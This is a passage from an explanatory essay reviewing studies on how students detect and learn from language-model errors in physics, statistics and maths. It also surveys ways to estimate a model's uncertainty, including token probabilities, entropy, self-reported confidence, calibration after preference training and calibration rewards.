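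Most of the students had already seen the easiest question, on rolling motion, as an exercise. They rated the correct answer 4.03 for accuracy and the ChatGPT answers about 2.1 on average. The hardest question was why scraps of paper in a glass of water gather in the middle of the bottom after someone stirs it. Friction slows the water at the bottom, creating a current that carries the scraps inwards. One ChatGPT answer gave the cause as a "buoyancy effect" and a "natural balancing of the currents". The students rated its language about as highly as the correct answer's, and its accuracy only slightly lower.

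On the two easier questions, students who expected to do well in an exam were better at telling the correct answer from the faulty ones than students who expected to do badly. On the hardest question, which was new to most of them, expecting a good mark made almost no difference, which fits what Li's learners described in interviews. The Göttingen students had agreed before the test that a chatbot's answers are not always correct (4.27 out of 5 on average), but this general awareness was not enough for them to reliably spot the faulty answers.

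Students gave higher marks for accuracy to answers they thought were better written, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. Dahlkemper and colleagues take this as evidence that good writing makes an answer seem more accurate. It could also work the other way, because an answer that makes sense is easier to read. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show students the same content in better and worse prose.

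Another early study, *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), compared physics students who solved problems with ChatGPT to others who used a search engine. The ChatGPT group averaged 1.04 points out of 12, and the search group averaged 1.83. Twelve students in the ChatGPT group scored zero. Both groups scored so low that the problems must have been very hard for them, but the difference is consistent with students accepting wrong answers they could not assess. Students with higher pre-test scores did better on the problems in the ChatGPT group but not in the search group, which may mean that students needed more prior knowledge to use ChatGPT's answers well than to use search results.

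Current models make fewer errors on problems like these. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), nearly all of the physics students who solved a problem with help from a model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, got the right answer, and most were fairly confident in it. In the discussion afterwards, students said that anyone who doesn't engage critically with help from a model or a human instructor can gain a false sense of confidence. They were also more likely to ask deep questions of instructors and classmates than of the model. The activity can't show what these students would have done with a wrong answer, but a long run of right answers gives a student little reason to start checking.

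### What students say they do

Most students who use language models have encountered errors, but surveys suggest that checking answers is not their first thought. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (Ibitoye and Popoola, 2026) surveyed 225 computing students between February and April 2026, and 83.87% reported receiving incorrect or confusing answers. That figure may rest on far fewer responses than it seems to. The paper says that 166 people completed the rating questions, but no whole number of people out of 166 gives 83.87%. The figure matches 26 out of 31, and the paper's other percentages for difficulties also fit whole numbers out of 31.

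Ibitoye and Popoola also asked students for the strategy that worked best for them. They mentioned giving the model detailed context 46 times and verification only 16 times. But the question was about "getting useful results", so students may have given prompting tips and left out verification even if they always check answers. Some of the 16 mentions may not be about checking the model, since the example given is of a student who uses the model to check their own answers when there is no answer key. If the student and the model make the same common mistake, the model will confirm the wrong answer.

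Students showed a similar emphasis in actual coursework. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students rated 82.2% of the outputs "perfect" and reported major hallucinations in only five. They described stepping in 172 times, for example by editing an output or changing the prompt. In 74.4% of these cases, the output did not suit the task, often because it was too generic or too complicated. Only 29 cases involved an error, about 3% of all exchanges.

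Nobody checked the outputs independently, so the 3% is not an error rate. Students may also have given high ratings to avoid extra writing, since anyone who chose a rating below "perfect" in the journal had to describe what they did about it. Much of the course was design work, where it is often more useful to ask whether an output suits the project than whether it is true.

The journals also recorded how confident the students were in judging each output's accuracy. On average, the same student was 0.43 points less confident, on a five-point scale, about an output with minor flaws than about one that seemed perfect. An output with an unnoticed error also seems perfect, so students are likely to be most confident in some of the judgements they get wrong.

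Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students to give examples of hallucinations and explain how they identified them. When students described what had gone wrong, nearly a quarter of their comments concerned incorrect or non-existent sources. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that students reported these errors often because they are easy to catch. Anyone can search for a cited paper, but spotting a flaw in an argument takes knowledge of the subject. They cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which medical trainees were 55% accurate at detecting AI hallucinations, and 44.2% accurate in complex cases.

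Some errors in explanations are easy to catch too. In the Munich statistics exam, GPT-4's feedback on a question about who owned cats and dogs mentioned birds and fish, which a student could see were not in the question. Herklotz and colleagues suggest that a student who confidently notices an error might even learn from the extra time spent on the question.

Just over half of the comments about identifying hallucinations described an impression, for example that an answer was illogical, too general or too long. The other 46% described verification. Most of these students compared the answer with another source, such as lecture slides, or ran the code. About 30% of the comments on verification described asking the same model again, asking it for a source or asking how confident it was. One student reasoned that an answer that changes each time is probably a guess, but this test would miss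 errors that the model repeats consistently.

Arguing with the model is no more dependable. Some students said the model kept returning to the same wrong answer, and one said it adopted the student's solution even when that solution was wrong. All of this evidence is self-reported, and Shoufan and Esmaeil did not test how often any of these methods worked.

When students were asked why models hallucinate, many correctly said that a model predicts likely words. Others thought the model searches a "database" and makes something up when it finds nothing. Some products do search the web, but the model still composes its answer token by token. The database view implies that complete data would eliminate errors. It also gives a student who receives the same wrong answer three times reason to think the model looked it up.

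## What wrong explanations do to learning

A student who believes a wrong explanation should learn less than one who reads a right one. Consistent with this, learners in Li and colleagues' statistics study who encountered the chatbot's errors solved at most about half as many practice problems as those who did not. But in two randomized experiments, people who read faulty explanations did better on a later test than people who had less help or none. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different comparisons, kinds of error and tests.

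### Gains from faulty feedback

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them work through twelve maths problems on a tutoring platform. The first group received accurate feedback from a language model, the second received feedback that contained hallucinations half the time, the third received feedback that always contained them, and the fourth received no feedback. Everyone took the same test before and after the problems, with two questions for each lesson, and the learning gain was the difference between the two scores.

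Learners who received only faulty feedback gained significantly more than those who received no feedback, as did learners who received only accurate feedback. The group with only faulty feedback also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion than the group without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the maths as a result. Learners did rate the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, which supports the claim that they noticed them. It is less certain that harder thinking produced the gain, because the extra time alone might have done so.

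The result for the group with 50% faulty feedback is harder to explain. This group received more accurate feedback than the 100% group, but its gain was not significantly larger than that of the group without feedback. Perhaps learners who saw only errors realized they should ignore the feedback and rely on themselves, whereas learners who saw a mixture couldn't tell which feedback to trust. The difference may also be due to chance, since each group had only about 63 people, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the two groups differ. The effect of mixed feedback matters because real tutoring always contains some errors, though usually far fewer, such as the 7% in the Munich statistics exam.

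Because the test questions were repeated, the gains also don't show that learners could solve new ones. A learner can improve on a repeated question just by working out its answer. Familiarity with the questions can't explain the differences between groups, though, since all four groups saw them twice.

Steinbach and colleagues' summary of the experiment contradicts itself about how useful learners found the feedback. They first report that the group with only faulty feedback rated it more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but later report that perceived usefulness declined as hallucinations increased. The ratings therefore don't show whether learners valued the faulty feedback.

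Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of repeated questions by testing people on new ones. Their participants practised high-school maths problems with different kinds of help and then answered similar questions without any. In the first experiment, with 1,200 participants, some saw only the correct answer to each practice problem and others also saw a language model's explanation. The explanations improved test scores, most of all for people who had tried the problem before reading one. Kumar and colleagues also looked at how participants solved the test questions, and concluded that they improved by adopting the strategies in the explanations.

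The second experiment included explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who read these learned less than people who read correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues concluded only that "certain types of errors" may do less damage than previously thought.

### Harm compared with what

Kumar and colleagues' faulty explanations led to less learning than correct explanations but more than a bare answer, so whether they did harm depends on the comparison. Li and colleagues made a comparison similar to the first, between learners who encountered errors and learners who encountered none, and also found that errors reduced learning. Steinbach and colleagues' most surprising result uses a lower baseline, a group that received no feedback.

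A student with no teacher or textbook must choose between a fallible chatbot and no help, so the comparison with no feedback is the relevant one. Someone deciding whether to pay for better error detection needs the comparison with error-free feedback, which shows how much more students would learn if the errors were gone.

That amount can't be large if correct explanations add little. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. In one problem, a homeowner has 1,600 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with two internal fences parallel to the sides of length *x*, so the correct equation is 4x + 2y = 1600. After each attempt, one group saw whether they were right and what the correct equation was. A second group also saw a general explanation and a diagram, and a third also saw a few sentences about their own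 mistake, which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote on the spot. Neither kind of explanation was reliably better than the correct equation alone.

This result seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, where explanations clearly helped. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A student who wrote 2x + 2y = 1600 and then sees the correct equation, 4x + 2y = 1600, can work out that the extra 2x comes from the two internal fences. But the answer to many maths problems is a single number, which doesn't show the method. When a student is learning what a p-value is, the explanation is itself the answer, so a wrong explanation leaves the student without a correct answer to learn from.

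### A right answer beside a wrong explanation

A wrong explanation may harm a learner less if the model's answer is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this combination by asking 160 adults in the United States to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants first read a short description of each style and classified six pictures. They then classified twelve more with one of four kinds of help, and a final six without help. Afterwards they described each style in their own words.

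OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the advice, which always named the right style, but in one group the explanation described features of a different style. The researchers chose explanations that participants could not refute just by looking at the picture. The last column of the table gives the average score for the written descriptions. A language model scored them against the correct characteristics, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human coders.

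| Help with the twelve pictures | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Right answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Right answer, right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had read wrong explanations were later about nine percentage points less accurate at classifying buildings than people who had read correct ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and the group with wrong explanations still did better than the group with no help. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless report "impaired procedural knowledge" (a reduced ability to do the task) in their abstract, although in their results section they find no support for the hypothesis that wrong explanations reduce this ability.

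Once the help ended, scores fell by 22.7 points in the group that had seen wrong explanations and by 22.5 points in the group that had seen only the right answer. Most of the drop in both groups was probably due to losing a reliable answer to copy.

The written descriptions provide better evidence of harm. The group with wrong explanations scored lowest. Its scores were significantly below those of the group that had seen only the right answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not clearly below those of the other two groups. With 40 people in each group, this is weak evidence that wrong explanations damage understanding more than performance. Participants could also reopen the correct descriptions of the styles while they practised, a protection that a student alone with a chatbot may lack.

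A statistics student with the 3% misconception would show the same split, getting full marks for rejecting the null hypothesis and going wrong only when asked why. An experiment that tests only final answers may therefore make a wrong explanation look harmless.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The best-known experiment on harm from AI tutoring used a chatbot that made many errors, but it may not show what those errors do to learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran it with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. They released the study as a working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, in 2024 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

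In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, pupils practised, and then they took a test without help. Each test problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only the textbook and their notes. A second group had GPT Base, a chatbot built on GPT-4 and much like the ChatGPT of the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes in its instructions. Its instructions also required it to give hints and never the full solution.

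| Group | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each chatbot group's score is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered test scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left test scores almost unchanged. Pupils who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the test.

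The researchers measured how often GPT Base was wrong by asking it "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message, ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42% of answers, and in 8% it used the right method but made an arithmetic error. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, wrote that these errors may have contributed to the lower test scores.

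Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch", copying its answers instead of doing the practice. The experiment can't show whether they are right, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It had the solutions, so it rarely made mistakes, and it withheld answers, so pupils had to do more of the work. Either change could have prevented the harm. To separate them, researchers would need two more groups, one whose chatbot gives complete, correct answers and one whose chatbot gives only hints, some of them wrong.

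Bastani and colleagues tried to separate the two causes statistically. If errors misled pupils, the harm should be greatest on test problems whose matching practice problem GPT Base often got wrong. During practice, pupils using GPT Base scored an estimated 36 percentage points higher than those with a textbook on problems it always answered correctly, but about nine points lower on problems where it always made a logical error. On the test, logical errors had no statistically significant effect.

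But the test estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of errors. Taken at face value, they imply that a chatbot that never erred would still have lowered test scores by 3.5 points, and that errors added about 2 more, a little over a third of the harm. The margin of error for logical errors alone is wide enough that they could account for nearly all of the harm or none of it. The researchers also measured error rates from their own queries, not from the answers each pupil saw, which makes an effect harder to detect. Errors were not assigned to problems at random either. GPT Base tended to fail on problems that pupils also found harder, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

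Other evidence from the same classrooms does support the idea that pupils copied answers. Most pupils with GPT Base just asked it for the answer. Its arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although pupils who followed the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. A pupil who copies a wrong solution without reading it learns neither the wrong method nor the right one.

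Current models would answer nearly all of these problems correctly, which would prevent much of the harm from errors, but students would be just as tempted to copy. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. Warnings about doubtful answers would not help students who copy correct ones.

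Li and colleagues' figures come from practice problems, not a later test. In the Turkish study, GPT Base's errors cut practice scores heavily but had a much smaller effect, if any, on the test that followed. Some of the loss that Li and colleagues measured might also have disappeared once the faulty chatbot was removed.

### Which errors do the damage

The errors in Kumar and colleagues' second experiment included arithmetic slips, and an explanation with such a slip can still teach the right method. Suppose a model works through the example of the 1,000 revision methods and correctly finds that 27 of the 97 apparent successes are useless, but miscalculates the percentage as 38% instead of 28%. A student who follows this explanation will get the next problem right if they divide correctly. If the model instead reports that 3% of the apparent successes are useless because p = 0.03, the student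 learns a wrong method and will repeat the error on later problems.

This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that people improve by adopting the strategies in explanations. People should pick up flawed strategies in the same way. Li and colleagues planted factual errors about statistics, which one would expect to reduce understanding. But no experiment has yet compared arithmetic slips with conceptual errors under otherwise equal conditions. The Turkish data offer little help, because both kinds of error affect pupils who copy an answer in much the same way.

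How easily learners can recognize an error also matters. Steinbach's learners rated faulty feedback as less accurate and spent more time on it, while Li's learners reported only about 15% of errors. In the other experiments, seeing the correct answer may have helped people recover. Kumar and colleagues' first experiment presented explanations with the correct answers. If the second experiment did the same, participants would have seen a correct answer next to an explanation that led to a different one. A student who asks a chatbot at home usually has no correct answer to compare with the explanation.

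When feedback approves a wrong answer, the student has no reason to recheck it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Feedback in Statistical Education* (2025) cites 2023 research by Li and others, which found that this kind of feedback is particularly harmful because students have difficulty detecting the error. Feedback that rejects a right answer at least gives the student a reason to recheck the work. The language models that Yasir and colleagues tested on logic proofs made both mistakes.

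The evidence on prior knowledge is mixed. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, learners with higher pre-test scores were better at recognizing faulty feedback as inaccurate, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how errors affected learning gains. In Li's study, practice scores dropped more among learners who knew less statistics. The results may differ because knowledge matters most when nothing else exposes the error. Even a weak student may become suspicious when every piece of feedback is wrong, but only someone who knows enough to question it will notice a single subtle error among sound explanations. Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, with about 63 people in each group, could also have missed a moderate effect of prior knowledge.

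The experiments suggest that a wrong explanation does little lasting harm when its method is sound, when the correct answer is on the page, or when the errors are frequent or obvious enough to make the learner doubt the source. It is likely to do the most harm when it misstates a concept that is new to the learner, looks like the correct explanations around it and nothing contradicts it, as with a self-consistent error about p-values.

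### Errors that someone marks

Teachers sometimes use erroneous worked examples, which are written solutions with a deliberate mistake for students to find or explain. A statistics teacher might write "p = 0.03, so there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true" on the board and ask what is wrong with it. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) cite research on such examples, along with Steinbach's experiment, as evidence that errors are not harmful in themselves and that their effect depends on how learners engage with them.

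Booth, Lange and colleagues (2013) added worked examples to a computer tutor for school algebra. Students had to explain the examples, which were labelled as right or wrong. The wrong examples, alone or together with right ones, seemed especially good for students' understanding of concepts. To explain why a labelled mistake is wrong, a student has to think about the principle it breaks. If the same mistake appears without a label in a chatbot's reply, the student will instead try to understand why it is right.

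Große and Renkl (2007), in *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples*, taught probability with either correct examples alone or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, and highlighted the errors for some learners. The mixture helped learners with good prior knowledge do better on unfamiliar problems. Those with little prior knowledge did better with correct examples alone, and they coped better with incorrect examples when the errors were highlighted. Even without highlighting, learners knew that they were studying errors, whereas someone reading a chatbot's wrong explanation does not. This research suggests that unmarked errors could harm beginners' learning and that flags might help, although flags based on a model's uncertainty will sometimes mark correct statements, while highlights in worked examples mark only real errors.

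Marking an error may work best if the learner then has to correct it. In a fourth group studied by Asher and colleagues, participants talked to a tutor built on Gemini 3.5 Flash after each answer. The tutor had the correct equation but withheld it and asked guiding questions. Participants corrected 64% of their errors. On test questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read an explanation, enough to move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The sessions took nearly twice as long. The errors were the learners' own, and the method depends on a tutor that has the right answer.

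Errors that people are confident in are not especially hard to correct. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then showed them the right answers. On a later test, people were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been sure of than those they had been unsure of. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. A common explanation is that people pay more attention when feedback surprises them.

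A student who confidently believes the 3% misconception might therefore learn the correct definition well once a teacher or textbook contradicts it. But the effect depends on that correction, and without it the student's confidence only makes checking less likely. A flag without a correct explanation can raise a doubt, but unlike the feedback Butterfield and Metcalfe's participants received, it doesn't give the student anything to replace the error with.

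Corrections can also fade. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) repeated this kind of experiment with science questions and tested half of the participants a week later. Confident errors were still more likely to stay corrected, but people had corrected fewer errors overall than on an immediate test. When people got a question wrong again after a week, they were more likely to repeat their original mistake if they had been confident in it.

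The experiments with language models followed learners for much less time. Spitzer's participants finished in about 15 minutes on average, Asher's in about 20, and the Turkish pupils took each test in the same session as the practice. Steinbach and colleagues list long-term effects among the questions for future research. A test at the end of the session can't show whether a misconception from a chatbot would disappear within days because the student barely took it in, or grow stronger each time the student used it in homework.

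## Estimating uncertainty from a single answer

A teacher can highlight the mistake in a worked example because she knows where it is, but software that flags a chatbot's explanations usually has no answer key, so it needs some other sign that an explanation may be wrong. The methods that take the least computation use the answer the student already has instead of asking the question again. A developer can look at the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model how sure it is, or train a probe on the model's internal activations.

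### Token probabilities

Suppose a statistics student asks what kind of variable a satisfaction rating is, and the model replies, "A rating is ordinal." This is right, because the categories have an order. If each word is one token, and the model gave the four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.3, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.205

For a long answer the product becomes too small to handle conveniently, so software adds logarithms instead. This sum is the sequence log-probability, which here is ln 0.205 ≈ −1.58.

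Each extra token can only lower the probability, so short answers automatically look more certain than long ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes the usual remedy, length normalization, as an ad hoc solution. It divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, N, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

P(s | x)^(1/N) = 0.205^(1/4) ≈ 0.67

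Perplexity, another common score, is the reciprocal of this number, about 1.49.

At a temperature of 1, the model would write this exact sentence in about 20.5% of samples, so the normalized score of 67% is not the sentence's probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) therefore recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalized scores for long answers, where raw probabilities become very small.

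Token entropy uses more of the available information. At each step it measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model filling the gap in "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". If it gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90. If one word had a probability of 0.9, the entropy would be about 0.4. The entropy is the same whichever word the software then picks.

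These scores carry some information about errors, at least in short answers. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) averaged the entropy over each answer that four mid-sized open models gave to trivia questions. The average separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of questions, including reading comprehension, biomedicine and school maths. Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.78 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.60 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. An AUROC of 0.60 means that when a right answer is paired at random with a wrong one, the right answer looks more doubtful in four pairs out of ten.

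An average can hide high uncertainty at a single point in the answer, so both teams also used the answer's highest entropy. Villani and colleagues' combined score improved on perplexity by less than 0.01 on average for each of those two models. Moslonka and colleagues gained more, reaching 0.82 to 0.86 on the trivia questions, but they trained their score on answers marked right or wrong.

### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

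In the four-word answer, almost all the doubt comes from "ordinal". Without that word the geometric mean would be 0.88. How to interpret the word's probability of 0.3 depends on what the model might have written instead. Suppose it gave "ordered" a probability of 0.4 and "ranked" 0.3. These mean nearly the same as "ordinal", so the model was undecided only about wording. If the alternatives were instead "nominal" at 0.4 and "continuous" at 0.3, both would be wrong, and the model would have been close to telling the student something false. The geometric mean is 0.67 and the entropy at the last word is 1.09 in both cases.

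Moslonka and colleagues found that their method raised false alarms when a model was uncertain about style or sentence structure, especially at the start of an answer. An explanation of p-values, for example, can begin in dozens of acceptable ways. Unusual vocabulary, which statistics students often need to read, causes a similar problem. As *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out, one rare word can lower the score of a whole answer, even if the model was confident about everything after it.

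A refinement called TokenSAR weights each token by how much the answer's meaning changes when that token is left out. This reduces the influence of words like "a" and "is". TokenSAR still can't tell the two cases in the example apart, because "ordinal" carries most of the meaning whether the alternative was "ordered" or "nominal". Doing so requires comparing the meanings of the alternatives, as methods based on repeated answers do.

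### Long explanations

A student who asks what a p-value is may get an answer of 200 tokens rather than four. If every token had a probability of 0.98, the probability of the whole explanation would be under 2%, far below the 20.5% of the hesitant four-word answer. Length normalization corrects this but can make a long answer look too certain. If the probability of one crucial word in the explanation falls from 0.98 to 0.3, the geometric mean falls only from 0.980 to 0.974, so a flag based on this score would probably miss the word.

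Uncertainty in a long answer tends to be concentrated in a few places. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), about 20% of token positions substantially influence how the reasoning continues. At the rest, the most likely token often has a probability above 0.9. The paper's training method averages over only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens to avoid diluting the signal. A detector could do the same, but in an explanation, many of those tokens would be choices of wording.

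Length normalization can also remove useful information. *TokUR* (2025) found that it consistently lowered the AUROC of two scores, one of them the plain log-likelihood, when they were used to detect incorrect solutions to maths problems. On all three of the paper's problem sets, treating longer solutions as less trustworthy was competitive with more elaborate methods. Models seem to write more when a calculation goes badly. But the length of an explanation also depends on how much detail the student requested, so a tutor that used length as a warning sign would penalize thorough explanations. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) cautions that normalization can introduce a bias of its own.

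The evidence on token scores comes mostly from short answers. Moslonka and colleagues did not study long outputs or extended reasoning, and Villani and colleagues list long-form answers as an open problem. Very short answers are difficult too, because their method loses power below about ten tokens.

### Reasoning before the answer, and hidden probabilities

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the answer's token probabilities measure. By the time the model writes "reject the null hypothesis", its reasoning may already have reached that conclusion, so the final words are almost certain whatever the quality of the reasoning. The probability of an answer s to a question x is really an average over all the chains of reasoning r that the model might have written:

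P(s | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(s | r, x)

Suppose that 60% of a model's chains of reasoning end in "reject" and 40% in "do not reject", and that each chain makes its own conclusion 99% likely. A student who gets "reject" receives a conclusion whose tokens have a probability of 0.99, although the model would give the opposite answer about 40% of the time. The uncertainty arises during the reasoning, where token probabilities also reflect choices of wording. A developer would have to sample several complete answers to estimate the 60%.

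A developer also needs access to the probabilities. A company that builds a study app usually sends each question to a model provider through an API, a connection between the two companies' software, and gets text back. Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. OpenAI's API gave at most 20 when Moslonka and colleagues wrote, and they found this was enough. For one of their models, the ten most likely tokens typically covered more than 99.99% of the probability, and detection stopped improving at about eight to ten tokens. Villani and colleagues note that other providers supply no probabilities.

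Without access to the model's token probabilities, a developer can sample repeatedly or run the finished answer through a separate open model and use that model's probabilities. Pesaranghader and Li warn that the second option measures the open model's uncertainty rather than that of the model that wrote the answer. The open model may assign a low probability to a correct explanation because it encodes less knowledge than the original model, or a very high probability to a common misconception.

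### Asking the model how sure it is

Any app can ask a model to state its confidence, because the request and the reply are both ordinary text. A typical prompt asks the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1. The model generates this number one token at a time, like the rest of its text, so there is no guarantee that answers rated 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

A related method also asks the model to judge its answer but reads the judgement from a token probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and its own proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They used the probability of the first option, which they called P(True), as the model's confidence. For the rating question, the model would see "A rating is ordinal" as the proposed answer. If it gave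 "True" a probability of 0.85 and "False" 0.15, P(True) would be 0.85. The choice between "ordinal" and "ordered" no longer matters, because both wordings should get the same verdict.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples, each with a question, a proposed answer and a verdict, made it reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they mainly helped the model choose suitable probabilities and did less to help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

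The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when it judged a correct option against a random wrong one from a multiple-choice test. Judging its own answers was harder, because a model writes only answers it already rates as fairly plausible. P(True) improved when the prompt also included other answers the model had sampled for the same question, but this requires more than one answer, and it helped less with long answers.

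Like other token probabilities, P(True) can be used only if the provider reveals it, in this case the probability of "True". It also requires a second request. If an app shows the model a whole explanation, a single verdict covers every claim in it.

### How preference training affected calibration

GPT-4 became less well calibrated during post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The report measured confidence as the probability the model gave to each answer option (A, B, C or D).

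Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in their own models and were not surprised, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever output earns the most reward. If people prefer answer A to answer B, a model earns the most by always giving A, even if it had good reason to give B a 30% probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses was significantly miscalibrated. The base version and a version trained to imitate good responses were better calibrated.

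Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed their preference-trained model's calibration on three tests by recalculating its probabilities at a temperature of 2.5, which spreads them more evenly. On a question with two options, this turns a confidence of 99% into about 86%. It doesn't change how answers to such questions rank by confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does.

Recalibration also can't separate answers that have identical scores. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. After adjustment, GPT-4o's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, was at most 4.8% on every test used. But a developer still couldn't use the adjusted scores to tell which of the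 answers originally scored 1.0 were most doubtful.

The same score can also correspond to very different accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would therefore have been sensible for GPT-4 but almost useless for GPT-3.5.

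All these models except Mistral's were tested on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities suit such questions unusually well because each option is a single letter, so the wording can't vary. This advantage disappears when a student asks for an explanation.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning before answering makes the answer's token probabilities harder to interpret, but it may improve the model's stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, even on factual questions, where the two were about equally accurate. The paper attributes the improvement to the way reasoning models explore alternatives and check their work, raising or lowering their confidence as they go. For example, a model that gets different results from two methods has a reason to state lower confidence.

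*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found a less uniform benefit. On tests that required a lot of reasoning, reasoning models were consistently more accurate and better calibrated. On factual tests, small-scale models that had learned to reason by imitating examples were often worse calibrated than ordinary models. More reasoning can expose a calculation mistake, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The open reasoning models also said "I don't know" significantly less often, which *Thinking Out Loud* interprets as a sign that they are less aware of the limits of their knowledge.

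A model's average confidence can look sensible and still be useless for flagging confabulated answers. Scale, which supplies AI training data and tests models, asked four OpenAI models for their confidence on GSM8K, a set of simple maths word problems.

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 96.4% | 100% |
| o3-mini (high) | 96.2% | 100% |
| o4-mini (high) | 96.9% | 99% |
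| o3 (high) | 96.7% | 84% |

The average stated confidence of o1 and o3-mini is within four points of their accuracy, but an average of 100% means that their stated confidence was near 100% on practically every question, including the 4% they got wrong. The most underconfident model, o3, either varied its confidence ratings or gave a lower number throughout, but these figures don't show whether it was less confident when it was wrong. Scale acknowledges that some of the errors may be mistakes in the test's answer key.

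### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can train a model to state accurate confidence. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing for the same reason as ordinary benchmarks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposed having the model write both an answer and a confidence q, and basing the reward on both. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this approach reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

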